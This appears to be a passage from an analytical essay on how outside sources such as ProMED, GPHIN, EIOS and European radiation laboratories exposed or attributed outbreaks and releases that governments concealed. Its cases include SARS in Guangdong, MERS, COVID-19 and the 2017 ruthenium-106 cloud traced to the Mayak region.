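The epidemic in Guangdong grew sharply in late January. Xu and colleagues (2004) later established in *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* that it peaked at about 55 new cases a day at the end of the first week of February.

On Saturday 8 February people in Guangzhou began forwarding a text message that read "There is a fatal flu in Guangzhou". According to Peterson, they forwarded it more than 125 million times in three days. By Saturday evening people on local websites were writing about bird flu and anthrax. According to the chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, the Guangdong government informed the central government that same day. But the health ministry had had experts in the province since January, and a second ministry team, led by a deputy minister, arrived on Sunday.

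On Monday 10 February local media published a circular that acknowledged the disease and advised people to ventilate rooms, wash their hands and disinfect the air with vinegar fumes. Pharmacies sold out of antibiotics and flu medicine, and some cities ran out of vinegar. The WHO office in Beijing received an e-mail about an infectious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong, and asked the ministry about it.

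ProMED's post went out that day too. Stephen Cunnion, a doctor and health consultant, had received an e-mail that morning asking about an epidemic in Guangzhou. The sender had an acquaintance there, from a teachers' chat room, who reported that the hospitals had closed and that "people are dying". In *Pneumonia*, Cunnion (2003) wrote that a search of ProMED's archives had found nothing, and asked whether anyone knew more. The story had passed through at least two people before it reached him, and nobody in the chain claimed to have seen a patient.

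The same post included a Hong Kong government news item about pneumonia on the mainland, which another reader had sent in. In it, Hong Kong's health secretary said officials had already contacted the Guangdong authorities to learn more. Subscribers therefore received the rumour along with a sign that it had some basis.

On 11 February, 87 days after the first known case, officials in Guangdong held press conferences about the outbreak, and the Chinese health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths to WHO.

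### Whether the post caused the report

The Chinese authorities had started to act before Cunnion's post on Monday. The official report came on Tuesday, which makes it look like a response to the post, and Hitt uses the two dates to show the value of ProMED. But according to WHO's outbreak notice of 12 February 2003, the 305 cases covered the period from 16 November to 9 February, so the count ended the day before the post. A notice from Guangzhou, in a copy published by the Hong Kong government, also gave the city's deaths as of 9 February. These figures alone don't show that officials intended to publish them, since Guangdong had required hospitals to report cases on a standard form since 3 February. By Monday, though, the local media were already carrying the circular, and a deputy health minister was in Guangzhou.

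Hong Kong had also approached Guangdong with questions, and WHO's Beijing office had asked the ministry directly. If an outside inquiry prompted the report to WHO, it was much more likely WHO's than a request on a mailing list. According to the analysis in the Institute of Medicine volume, the text messages forced the provincial government to hold the press conference. The same analysis dates the ministry's report to WHO to around 7 February, in which case the post could not have prompted it. WHO's own records give 11 February, and they are better evidence of when WHO received the report.

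More likely, the post and the report had a common cause. The epidemic was at its height, hospital staff were falling ill, and hundreds of thousands of people were discussing it by telephone. Some of that talk was bound to reach a foreigner with an e-mail account at about the time officials could no longer avoid an announcement. The announcement would almost certainly have come on the same day if Cunnion had never written to ProMED. WHO's question is more likely to have mattered, at least to when the ministry reported to WHO, and it also began with an e-mail from outside official channels.

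The fruitless November signal also contrasts less sharply with the quick result in February than it seems to, because the ministry answered WHO the day after a request in both December and February. But more was known in China by February. In December the ministry had laboratory results that pointed to ordinary flu, and the public had heard of nothing else. By February it had a list of cases from six cities, and it could not have told WHO that all was normal without contradicting what Guangdong was telling its own residents. Officials also had little left to gain from silence, because the panic they wanted to avoid had already begun.

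Besides secrecy, *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* (2013) attributes the long delay to a shortage of field investigators and laboratory testing in southern China. "We did not realize it was a serious epidemic," a provincial disease-control official told reporters in February 2003, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Chinese outbreak kills five, prompts panic buying of medicine*. The claim is believable for December but less so for the end of January, when the province had a top-secret report on the outbreak.

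### After the admission

China had now admitted the outbreak, but with reassurances that proved wrong. Guangzhou's government announced on 11 February that the illness was "comprehensively" under control. Three days later, WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) reported the national authorities' statement that the outbreak was coming under control. When some Chinese journalists began to question how officials had handled the outbreak, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the reporting on 23 February. China published Guangdong's figures up to the end of February, 792 cases and 31 deaths, only on 26 March. WHO's experts could not enter the province until April.

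The warning did little to protect Hong Kong. On 11 February its director of health, Margaret Chan, said that the city's surveillance had found no unusual pattern of pneumonia (Hong Kong Department of Health, 2003). Ten days later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel while ill and infected at least a dozen guests and visitors. Some of them carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. In Hanoi the WHO doctor Carlo Urbani examined one of them and raised the alarm on 28 February. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March.

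These patients were the nearest equivalent to the fallout at Forsmark, because they were physical evidence that foreign doctors could examine without China's permission. But by the time the doctors had this evidence, the disease had already begun to spread in their own countries.

### Beijing's missing cases and Jiang Yanyong

SARS had reached Beijing by the beginning of March, shortly before the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Staff at the city's military hospitals were briefed on the danger and told to keep quiet to avoid disturbing the session. This account comes from Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at one of those hospitals.

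Part of the undercounting that followed was deliberate. City officials concealed the extent of the outbreak from the Communist Party's leaders and the public. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, and those 16 withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. But Chinese officials also told GAO that many cases went unreported because the city had no system for collecting case reports from its hospitals. So perhaps nobody in the government knew the true figure.

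On 2 April WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong. China's cabinet, relying on a briefing from the health ministry, declared SARS under effective control, and the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a news conference that China was safe. Jiang was furious and e-mailed two television stations to accuse the minister of lying. Neither station pursued the story, but *Time* magazine did and published it on its website on 9 April.

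The authorities abandoned their official position within the next two weeks. On 15 April a WHO team got permission to visit military hospitals, and the next day it estimated that Beijing might have as many as 200 cases, compared with the official figure of 37. On 17 April the Party's top leaders warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate reports. On 20 April the authorities announced 339 previously undisclosed cases, which brought the national total to 1,959, and dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong.

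Jiang's disclosure is far more likely than the ProMED post to have produced an official admission. Jiang accused a named minister of a particular falsehood, and WHO could test the accusation by visiting the hospitals. The WHO team's estimate was more than five times the official count. But GAO credits the combined pressure from WHO, the US government and the international media, and the travel warning had already made silence more damaging. National leaders may also have learned something new from the disclosure, because Beijing's officials had been deceiving their superiors.

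Jiang belonged to the military hospital system that was hiding the cases and knew about them from the inside, so this was not strictly outside detection either. The outsiders were a publisher that Chinese censors did not control and, later, inspectors whose estimate was taken seriously abroad.

### How talk differs from fallout

Talk is much easier to trace to its source than radiation because it usually includes a place name. Cunnion's correspondent named Guangzhou, whereas the Swedes needed isotope ratios and wind trajectories to narrow the source of the radiation to five Soviet sites.

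However, governments can suppress talk, unlike iodine in rainwater. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* cites press reports of two editors who lost their jobs over a confidential SARS document, and of an arrest for spreading the rumour that an unknown epidemic had reached Beijing. China's public security ministry said that police had investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumors" by internet or mobile phone. Censorship especially limits GPHIN, because a news scanner finds only what has been published. Where the state controls the press, the scanner partly depends on the government whose silence it is supposed to get around. According to Nieman Reports' *Medical Reporting*, the press did not cover the first outbreak in Guangdong, and news of it travelled mostly by text message. ProMED was better placed to catch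 it, since it needed only one private message to cross the border.

Rumours can also be wrong. The e-mail to WHO's Beijing office reported more than 100 deaths, but Guangdong had recorded only 55 by the end of April. Guangzhou had over a hundred cases at the time, so someone may have misreported cases as deaths. Such exaggeration helps officials who want to deny everything, because a spokesman could have truthfully rejected the hundred deaths and the anthrax while saying nothing about a real epidemic.

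The Swedes could check a doubtful reading by taking another sample, but WHO could not investigate in China without the government's consent. To check a rumour about an outbreak in Guangdong, it had to ask the Chinese health ministry, and in December it had been satisfied with the ministry's answer.

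## Later outbreaks and what news scanning has added

WHO had asked Beijing about rumours during the SARS outbreak, but no treaty specifically obliged China to answer. *Hot Spots in a Wired World* (Heymann, Rodier and colleagues, 2001) explained that WHO was supposed to wait for a government's official notification before responding to a suspected outbreak, but in practice it already checked rumours. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes a verification process that served to speed up the response to real outbreaks and to spare countries the economic damage of false reports. The 2005 Regulations, in force since June 2007, gave this practice a legal basis and deadlines.

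### What Articles 9 and 10 require

Article 9 lets WHO take account of reports from any source, including newspapers, e-mail lists and individual doctors. Before acting on such a report, WHO must assess it, tell the government concerned and try to get that government to verify it. Article 10 gives the government 24 hours from WHO's request to at least acknowledge it and to send whatever public health information is available on the event. The text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

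A rumour gains official standing when WHO asks a ministry about it, because the ministry then has 24 hours from the request to answer. A ministry can still delay its own notification by assessing an event slowly, but this matters less because slow assessment doesn't postpone the deadline for answering WHO.

A government that says nothing also gives up some confidentiality. The limits on what WHO may tell other governments apply to a state's own notification or consultation, but not to unofficial reports. WHO must send all governments, in confidence, whatever information they need to respond to a risk. Once it has shared a state's information with other governments, WHO may also publish it if the event is already public knowledge, for example through a newspaper story, and people need an authoritative account.

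If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough to justify it. An amendment that took effect in September 2025 changed the wording from WHO "may" do so to WHO "should" do so. The United States rejected the amendments, so the older wording still applies to it.

Article 9 gives informants less protection. WHO must make the unofficial information available to states, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor who writes to WHO from a country that treats outbreaks as state secrets has to trust WHO officials to decide whether confidentiality is justified.

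Most checking starts less formally. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO analysts discard a report, monitor it for up to a week or two, or ask for more information. They can ask WHO's country offices or other UN agencies before sending the government a formal request. WHO has a presence in 147 countries, territories and areas, and can sometimes verify an event before the government replies.

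The Regulations entitle WHO to an answer, but WHO cannot enter a country without consent, take samples, demand hospital records or punish a false reply. The government also decides, in effect, what information is "available", and the Regulations give WHO no way to make it answer completely.

### MERS: a post from Jeddah

In June 2012 a man with severe pneumonia died in a private hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian virologist who worked there, could not identify the virus and sent a sample to a laboratory in Rotterdam, which helped show it was a new coronavirus. Zaki announced the finding on ProMED on 20 September. The disease later became known as Middle East respiratory syndrome, or MERS.

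About three months had passed since the patient first sought medical help. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) attributes the delay to the lack of a definitive laboratory diagnosis. There is little reason to suspect a cover-up at that stage. The Saudi authorities may not have known that they had a new disease.

Two days after the post, the United Kingdom told WHO about a patient from Qatar in a London hospital who had recently been in Saudi Arabia. His virus was almost identical to the one from Jeddah. Article 9 also requires a state that finds an imported case pointing to a risk abroad to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Because of the British report, confirmation of the disease no longer depended on the Saudi government.

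According to *Unfettered flow* (Burki, 2023), the Saudi government issued a notice to ProMED after the post, and officials acknowledged the cases within days. Zaki lost his job and returned to Egypt.

The argument that ProMED exposed MERS is much stronger than the argument that it exposed SARS, because nothing suggests that an official announcement of MERS was coming. The post and the British case together very probably led to the Saudi admission. This was only partly outside detection, because the first person to notice the new virus worked in a Saudi hospital. That insider needed a foreign laboratory to identify the virus and a foreign mailing list to publish the result.

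Saudi Arabia still did not disclose the full number of cases. In June 2014, after a large outbreak in Jeddah and the dismissal of the health minister, the health ministry reviewed its records and added 113 cases to its previous total of 575. Foreign laboratories had shown that the virus existed, but they could not count patients in Saudi hospitals.

### COVID-19: exposure within a day, disclosure still incomplete

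On 30 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, China, sent hospitals urgent internal notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. Copies appeared online within hours. That evening in the United States, ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, received a Chinese social media report about the outbreak from a colleague in Taiwan. She told Burki that she and others spent an hour and a half looking for a second, independent source. Their post compared the online chatter to the first rumours of SARS and asked for more information. An automated American system issued an alert at about the same time, but rated the outbreak only three out of five for seriousness.

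By then it was already 31 December in Wuhan. The city's health commission publicly reported 27 cases that afternoon, so soon after the ProMED post that the post is unlikely to have been the cause. The notices had gone to hospitals across the city and were circulating on Chinese social media, so the commission could conceal little by staying silent. Doctors in Wuhan had detected the outbreak, and the evidence that reached ProMED was a leaked document from the commission itself.

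On 31 December, WHO's office in China found the city's statement on the commission's website, and WHO's news scanner, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), picked up the ProMED post. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and again the next day, and they reported 44 cases on 3 January. This response took longer than the 24 hours set in Article 10, though China's first report on SARS had taken nearly three months.

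China withheld the information that other countries needed most. The Associated Press later reported that several government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome in early January and that officials kept it back for more than a week. Other countries needed the genome to develop a specific test. A team in Shanghai published one on 11 January, through an Australian colleague, and official laboratories then released theirs. The authorities maintained that they had no clear evidence of spread between people until a leading government adviser, Zhong Nanshan, confirmed it on television on 20 January. Police in Wuhan had already reprimanded eight people for spreading rumours.

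Infected travellers gave outsiders evidence they could use without China's consent. By 17 January Thailand and Japan had found three cases among people who had come from Wuhan, while the city's official count stood at 41. Researchers at Imperial College London used the three cases to estimate how many people were really infected. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served an area of some 19 million. If roughly ten days passed between infection and detection, about 33,000 people would have flown out in that time, or one in 575 of the population. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 in and around Wuhan (3 × 575). The estimate ranged from about 400 to 4,500, and even the lower end was about ten times the official figure.

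A leak and the foreign readers who noticed it exposed the outbreak abroad, and Wuhan admitted it at almost the same moment, probably for its own reasons. Neither those readers nor WHO obtained full disclosure. In June 2025, WHO's scientific advisers on the origins of the virus were still waiting for China to provide genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and information about the city's laboratories.

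### How often outsiders are first

The best-known measure of how much news scanning contributes comes from *Hot Spots in a Wired World*, which estimated that about 65% of the world's first news of infectious disease events came from informal sources. WHO verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries between July 1998 and August 2001, and GPHIN had picked up the first report of 56% of them.

Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, searched ProMED's archive to find out who had first told the public about outbreaks that WHO listed in its public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, between 1996 and 2009. Of the 266 outbreaks with enough information, government sources were first in 61%. Other sources were first in 39%, far below the 65% reported earlier, and the researchers noted the difference.

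The two studies probably differ mainly because they measured different things. Heymann and Rodier's team recorded how the news first reached WHO, whereas Mondor's recorded who first made it public. If a health minister holds a press conference and GPHIN finds a newspaper report of it, WHO has learned of the outbreak informally, but the government was still the first to disclose it. The lower figure of 39%, which is still large, is therefore the better guide to how often outsiders expose an outbreak.

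Mondor and colleagues also found that the median time from the start of an outbreak to the first public report was 23 days when a non-governmental source reported it first and 33 days when a government did. The difference was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared when they adjusted for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS. The two medians also come from separate groups of outbreaks, so the difference does not mean that outsiders reported the same outbreak 10 days before governments did.

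### Faster discovery, slower disclosure

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) examined whether the world had become quicker at finding outbreaks, using 281 outbreaks with a known starting date from the same WHO bulletins. The estimated median time from the first symptoms or medical visit was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public communication. Discovery became about 7% quicker each year and public communication about 6%.

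Kluberg and colleagues extended the data to 2014, bringing the total to 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery was now 20 days, but the median time to public communication was still 32 days. WHO's bulletin typically appeared after 49 days. Over the whole period, discovery improved by 5.5% a year and communication by only 2.5%. Better laboratories and more internet access can help people find an outbreak sooner, but somebody must also be willing to announce it.

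Their figures differ by political system. In the quarter of outbreaks from the most democratic countries, the median was 17 days to discovery and 23 to public communication. In the quarter from the least democratic, it was 10 days to discovery and 32.5 to communication. The difference between the two medians grows from 6 days in the most democratic quarter to 8.5, 12 and then 22.5 in the least democratic. We would expect this pattern if less democratic governments withheld bad news for longer.

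The pattern is only suggestive, because the margins of error are wide and Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend by political system. The difference between two medians is also not the same as the typical delay in a single outbreak. Geography may explain part of the pattern, since outbreaks in the western Pacific were discovered faster than in any other region, at a median of 5 days, and took 19 days to become public.

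### Head starts and false alarms

In *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (2015), Bahk, Scales and colleagues compared the first official and first informal reports of 111 outbreaks between June and December 2012. The official report came a median of 1.26 days after the informal one, though it was first in 30% of cases. The two reports contained the same information in 61% of cases.

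An informal report can appear shortly before the official one without any independent detection. In one of the study's typical examples, an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Stoke-on-Trent, England, the BBC reported seven cases 31 minutes before the British health agency reported the same number. The BBC may well have got the number from officials. The sample also favoured open governments, because the researchers began with official reports and then looked for matching informal ones, which excluded any outbreak that a government never reported.

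Longer head starts come with many more useless reports. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting Project* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) tested seven scanning systems, including GPHIN and ProMED, on reports of H5N1 bird flu from March 2010. It compared their results with 29 events that WHO or the World Organisation for Animal Health had officially reported, 14 in humans and 15 in animals.

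The first test imitated an analyst's daily work and covered six of the systems. Each system found between 31% and 38% of the events before the official report. Only 3% to 24% of the items each system flagged were timely first reports of a real event. Pooling the six raised the share of events found to 72%, but an analyst would have had to read 788 items to find 21 events. Most of the other 767 were duplicates, late reports or items on something else, so few were false rumours.

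The second test was easier because the researchers already knew the events and searched each system's records for them. Together, the seven systems had found 27 of the 29 events, on average about 10 days before the official report. Six events appeared in only one system's records, and two appeared in all seven. Losing one system could therefore mean missing outbreaks that no other system would have caught.

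More recent experience in South Korea confirms how much human work news scanning takes. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight trained staff used EIOS from June to October 2023. The system gave them 99,945 items, of which 425, or one in 235, proved to be events worth recording. They found eight events, including dengue fever in Bangladesh and botulism in France, an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. But the affected governments may have announced these outbreaks long before WHO did.

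### What the timing data cannot show

None of these studies shows that outsiders made governments disclose anything. In a typical case, a newspaper reports an outbreak on Monday and the ministry confirms it on Wednesday. The dates don't show whether the ministry gave in to pressure or was waiting for a laboratory result that arrived on Tuesday.

Long-term trends have the same problem. Kluberg and colleagues found that, on any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered after the new Regulations took effect in June 2007 than before. When they moved the dividing line to June of other years, the contrast was greatest for 2005, two years before the Regulations applied, so something else probably contributed. The chance of public communication did not rise significantly after 2007. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting*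 suggests that internet access and press freedom were other influences, and both internet access and news scanning spread in the same years as the new rules. Mondor and colleagues thought that better unofficial reporting might have pushed governments to speed up, but said their data could not test this.

The samples also omit the most important cases, the outbreaks that governments successfully hid. Nearly all the studies begin with outbreaks that WHO or a government eventually reported, and WHO generally verifies an outbreak only with the consent of the national authorities. The studies may therefore measure mainly how quickly cooperative governments report outbreaks.

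Earlier detection does not necessarily reduce the harm, either. *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, an MDedge article by one of the 2010 study's authors, said that evidence of better outcomes was lacking. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference in the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic?* says that quicker testing of samples from California might have led to a global alert about a week earlier in the 2009 flu pandemic. By then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States.

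### How the watchers weakened

GPHIN's analysts warned health officials in Canada and abroad mainly by sending alerts when a report looked serious. Managers at Canada's public health agency began to require more senior officials to approve the alerts, and the alerts stopped in May 2019. They resumed only in August 2020, after the *Globe and Mail* had revealed that they had stopped. Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that GPHIN had issued no alert about the new coronavirus.

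The government also appointed an independent panel, which reported in 2021. It found that GPHIN's analysts had noticed the news from Wuhan on 30 December 2019 and put it in the next day's report to Canadian officials. However, GPHIN did not alert its foreign subscribers. An alert on 31 December would probably have made little difference to WHO, which already had the same news from two other sources. If GPHIN had been the only system to notice, as happens with some outbreaks, the lack of an alert could have been harmful. The panel called for clearer rules on who decides to issue an alert, and for better technology.

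ProMED did not depend on a government, but it was short of money. In January 2023 Burki put its running costs at only about $1 million a year. Donors were reluctant to pay for salaries and routine computing, and its former editor Lawrence Madoff complained that philanthropists preferred "new and shiny initiatives" involving artificial intelligence. That July the society that runs ProMED announced it would start charging for subscriptions. In August about twenty moderators stopped work in protest over unpaid stipends and how the society was managing the service. ProMED survived but lost experienced people. In 2025 Boston University launched a free alternative called BEACON, which combines AI with human experts and employs some of ProMED's former staff.

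EIOS has become the central system. WHO set it up in 2017 with outside partners and released a new version in October 2025. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework for the Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system* (2026) describes it as an important part of the daily work of Germany's national public health institute. But EIOS relies partly on other organizations' scanning systems. In 2023 it was still taking in articles from GPHIN, and three of the articles behind South Korea's eight early detections came from GPHIN. EIOS would therefore lose some of its material if GPHIN weakened.

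EIOS also depends on government funding, because WHO does. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth after the United States, long its largest donor, announced that it was leaving. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

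## Releases that were detected but never admitted

No government has admitted causing the cloud of radioactive ruthenium that crossed Europe in autumn 2017, even though laboratories in many countries measured it, which made it harder to dismiss than a rumour. In August 2019 Russia did admit a deadly explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on the White Sea, but its account kept changing and several of its monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad. The two cases test whether outsiders can attribute a release without the responsible party's help, and whether silence then harms that party more than admission would.

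### The cloud over Europe

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told colleagues abroad that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Nuclear fission produces this isotope, which has a half-life of about a year. The laboratory used the Ring of Five, an informal network that Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark founded in the mid-1980s. The network now links laboratories in 22 countries. Most of these laboratories change their air filters on Mondays, so they could check quickly. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported ruthenium the same day, and within two days national authorities were informing the public.

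In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) gathered more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 fallout measurements. The highest air reading, from Zimnicea in southern Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, meaning that one ruthenium atom decayed about every six seconds in each cubic metre of air. The network's laboratories can typically detect levels more than ten thousand times lower. Nobody had found the isotope in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl, so these readings, unlike the first Finnish ones in 1986, could not be confused with natural background.

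The cloud was harmless to people in Europe. By a rough calculation, someone who breathed the air at Zimnicea for three days at its peak level would have received about one microsievert, less than people get from natural sources in a day. People near the source may have been in more danger. France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, estimated a release of 100 to 300 terabecquerels (trillions of becquerels), enough to warrant protective measures within a few kilometres.

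### From air filters to the southern Urals

The filters contained almost no other radioactive material. A damaged reactor would have released many substances at once, so the ruthenium must have been separated from the others before the release. Medical sources also contain ruthenium-106, but typically less than ten million becquerels each. Masson and colleagues estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels, which would have required some 25 million medical sources.

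That left reprocessing, in which a plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. During this process, some of the ruthenium turns into a gas, separates from the other materials, and can escape if the plant fails to trap it.

A few sensitive stations also found traces of ruthenium-103, which can be used to date the fuel. This isotope has a half-life of 39 days, so its activity relative to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days. By October 2017 the ratio was about 1 to 3,700. That is twelve or thirteen halvings below the normal ratio for fuel fresh from a reactor, which implies that this fuel had left the reactor 530 to 590 days earlier. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019), most reprocessing plants wait at least four years before handling used fuel, because younger fuel is so radioactive.

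The researchers narrowed down the region using measurements from Romania, where dozens of stations took samples several times a day. Ruthenium appeared across the east of the country on 29 September and then moved west. The plume was about 600 kilometres wide, roughly the width of Romania, so it must have come from far away. The researchers also traced the winds backwards, as the Swedes had done in 1986. Some of the trajectories that ended at Zimnicea had passed the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals, which has a reprocessing plant, on 25 or 26 September. But only two passed very close to it, and the researchers called Mayak "a likely candidate" rather than the proven source.

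Later work strengthened the case. Hopp, Zok and colleagues measured the stable forms of ruthenium on five air filters from Vienna in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020). Four filters from other dates held natural ruthenium, but the one from the week of the cloud held a mixture that matched used fuel from VVERs, a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Several countries run such reactors, but few of them have reprocessing plants, and Mayak routinely handles fuel from one VVER model.

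Most attempts to model the release also point to Mayak or its surroundings. Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 130 to 1,100 terabecquerels in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* (2025), so the amount is much less certain than the place. One exception on location is *Adaptation of the RODOS system for analysis of possible sources of Ru-106*, where the best match was near Novaya Zemlya, a military test site in the Russian Arctic. This result casts some doubt on Mayak but still points to a source in Russia.

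### What the Russian agencies said

On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. None declared an accident. On 9 October regional authorities in Chelyabinsk, where Mayak is located, and neighbouring Sverdlovsk ruled out a release from their territory.

The Russian weather service, Roshydromet, had evidence that the cloud had been near Mayak. Air samples from Argayash and Novogorny, both within 100 kilometres of the complex, contained 986 and 440 times as much ruthenium as in the previous month, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Roshydromet called this "extremely high contamination" in a statement on 21 November that drew worldwide attention. The service's head, Maxim Yakovenko, denied a cover-up and said that the data had been on its website since 13 October. He also said that the levels were thousands of times below the permissible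 limit and did not show where the ruthenium came from.

Mayak denied any involvement the same day. On 22 November Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that runs Mayak, said that none of its sites had had an incident in September or October. Rosatom denied the accident even though Russia's weather service had confirmed the trace and contributed some of the most useful data.

The IAEA said it could not determine the location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". It also does not rate an accident's severity until the state concerned has reported it. Jean-Luc Lachaume, a French nuclear safety commissioner, told Physics Today that the release probably deserved a level 4 or 5 on the international scale, on which Three Mile Island was a 5 and Chernobyl a 7. Russia could avoid such a rating by not reporting the release. It could also argue that the Early Notification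 Convention did not apply, since the release was harmless abroad.

### The Russian objections and the replies

Russian officials suggested, among other explanations, that a satellite with a ruthenium power source had burned up in the atmosphere. But space organisations reported no missing satellite, and falling debris should have left more ruthenium at high altitude than near the ground. An Austrian station at 3,105 metres measured 0.17 millibecquerels per cubic metre when a lowland station measured 4.9. Ruthenium-103 would also make little sense in a satellite, because it decays quickly. Even scientists at the Russian weather service and its research institute favoured a source on the ground. Shershakov, Borodin and Tsaturov (2019), in *Assessment of Possible Location Ru-106 Source in Russia in September–October 2017*, judged the southern or central Urals the most probable location.

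Yakovenko pointed out that concentrations in Romania were up to twice those in Russia. But the Romanian samples covered only hours and so caught the peak, while a filter changed weekly mixes a two-day plume with five days of clean air. When Masson's team converted every reading to a seven-day average, the Romanian levels no longer stood out.

Mayak argued that breaking one of the usual ruthenium sources, which contain at most 10 curies, could not have caused detections more than 500 kilometres away. That is probably true but irrelevant, because 250 terabecquerels is nearly 700 times as much and the European researchers suspected reprocessing, not a broken source. Bellona, an environmental group, reported that a regional minister in Chelyabinsk found it suspicious that the French had been first to confirm the cloud, because France has a reprocessing plant that competes with Mayak. But the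 first alert came from Italy, and German calculations also suggested the southern Urals.

Russia's best argument against a release at Mayak is that little ruthenium was found in the ground nearby. A deputy director of the Russian Academy of Sciences' nuclear safety institute said a release there would have left soil concentrations hundreds of thousands of times the norm. Roshydromet found at most 343 becquerels per square metre within 20 kilometres of the site. CRIIRAD, a French campaign group, took eight soil samples in December 2017, but access restrictions kept it about 16 kilometres or more from the site. Only one sample, from the west-southwest, was clearly contaminated, at 580 to 1,200 becquerels. Masson and colleagues conceded that this was less than one might expect from a major release. They replied that a plume could have passed between so few sampling points and that scientists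 poorly understand how gaseous ruthenium settles, which could plausibly explain the low readings but doesn't show that a release occurred there.

World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* quotes Rosatom's response to the 2019 study at length. Rosatom also said that such a release would have set off alarms at the plant, and that an independent laboratory had checked 250 employees and found no excess exposure. A tall chimney might have carried the gas over the employees' heads, but outsiders have no way to find out. Rosatom added that experts from an international inquiry had inspected Mayak in 2017. But the foreign members of the Academy's commission received their invitations only in January 2018.

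The European researchers' guess about the cause is weaker than their case for the region. They suspect the release came from work on an intense cerium-144 source that Mayak had agreed to make for SOX, a neutrino experiment in Italy. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days, so making the source small and strong enough required spent fuel that had left the reactor unusually recently, which would explain the age of the ruthenium. In December 2017 the experiment's leaders told collaborators about "unexpected problems" at Mayak, and the project was cancelled two months later. Rosatom answered that its cerium work at the time used material with barely detectable traces of ruthenium. If Rosatom is right, the release had another cause, but the evidence from winds and isotopes still points to the same region.

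The commission met in January and April 2018. According to Lachaume, who attended, all its foreign members thought the source lay in the Mayak region, but the Russian members disagreed. The commission published no final report. *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, an account by ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, says that its request for on-site measurements "did not receive a positive answer". In January 2025, Van Leuven and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet officially declared a release.

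The attribution in this case satisfied most specialists but did not make Russia admit anything. The party under suspicion controls the evidence that could settle the question, such as the plant's own records and samples from inside the fence.

### Nyonoksa: an admission that kept changing

Russian sources disclosed the explosion near Nyonoksa on 8 August 2019. The defence ministry announced it the same day as a fire and explosion during a test of a liquid-fuelled engine, with two dead, and said that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk, however, reported on its website that two meters had registered a brief rise in radiation, then removed the report that evening. Krzyzaniak's (2019) chronology for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists the later additions to the account.

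On 10 August Rosatom said that five of its employees had died and that the test had involved "isotopic sources". The next day officials at the dead scientists' institute described work on small power sources using fissile material. On 13 August the weather service confirmed the rise in radiation, and Severodvinsk officials said residents of a village had been advised to leave for two hours. The governor then denied any evacuation, and the authorities withdrew the advice. President Vladimir Putin said on 19 August that background radiation had not increased. Two days later he said the accident had happened during work on a promising weapon.

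Foreign instruments added rather little. According to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019), four stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests recorded an event at the time of the explosion. Russia had already announced an explosion, however. Norway found radioactive iodine near the Russian border, as it does six to eight times a year, and could not link it to the accident. Norwegian seismologists reported a second explosion two hours after the first, then said it might have come from a mine in Finland.

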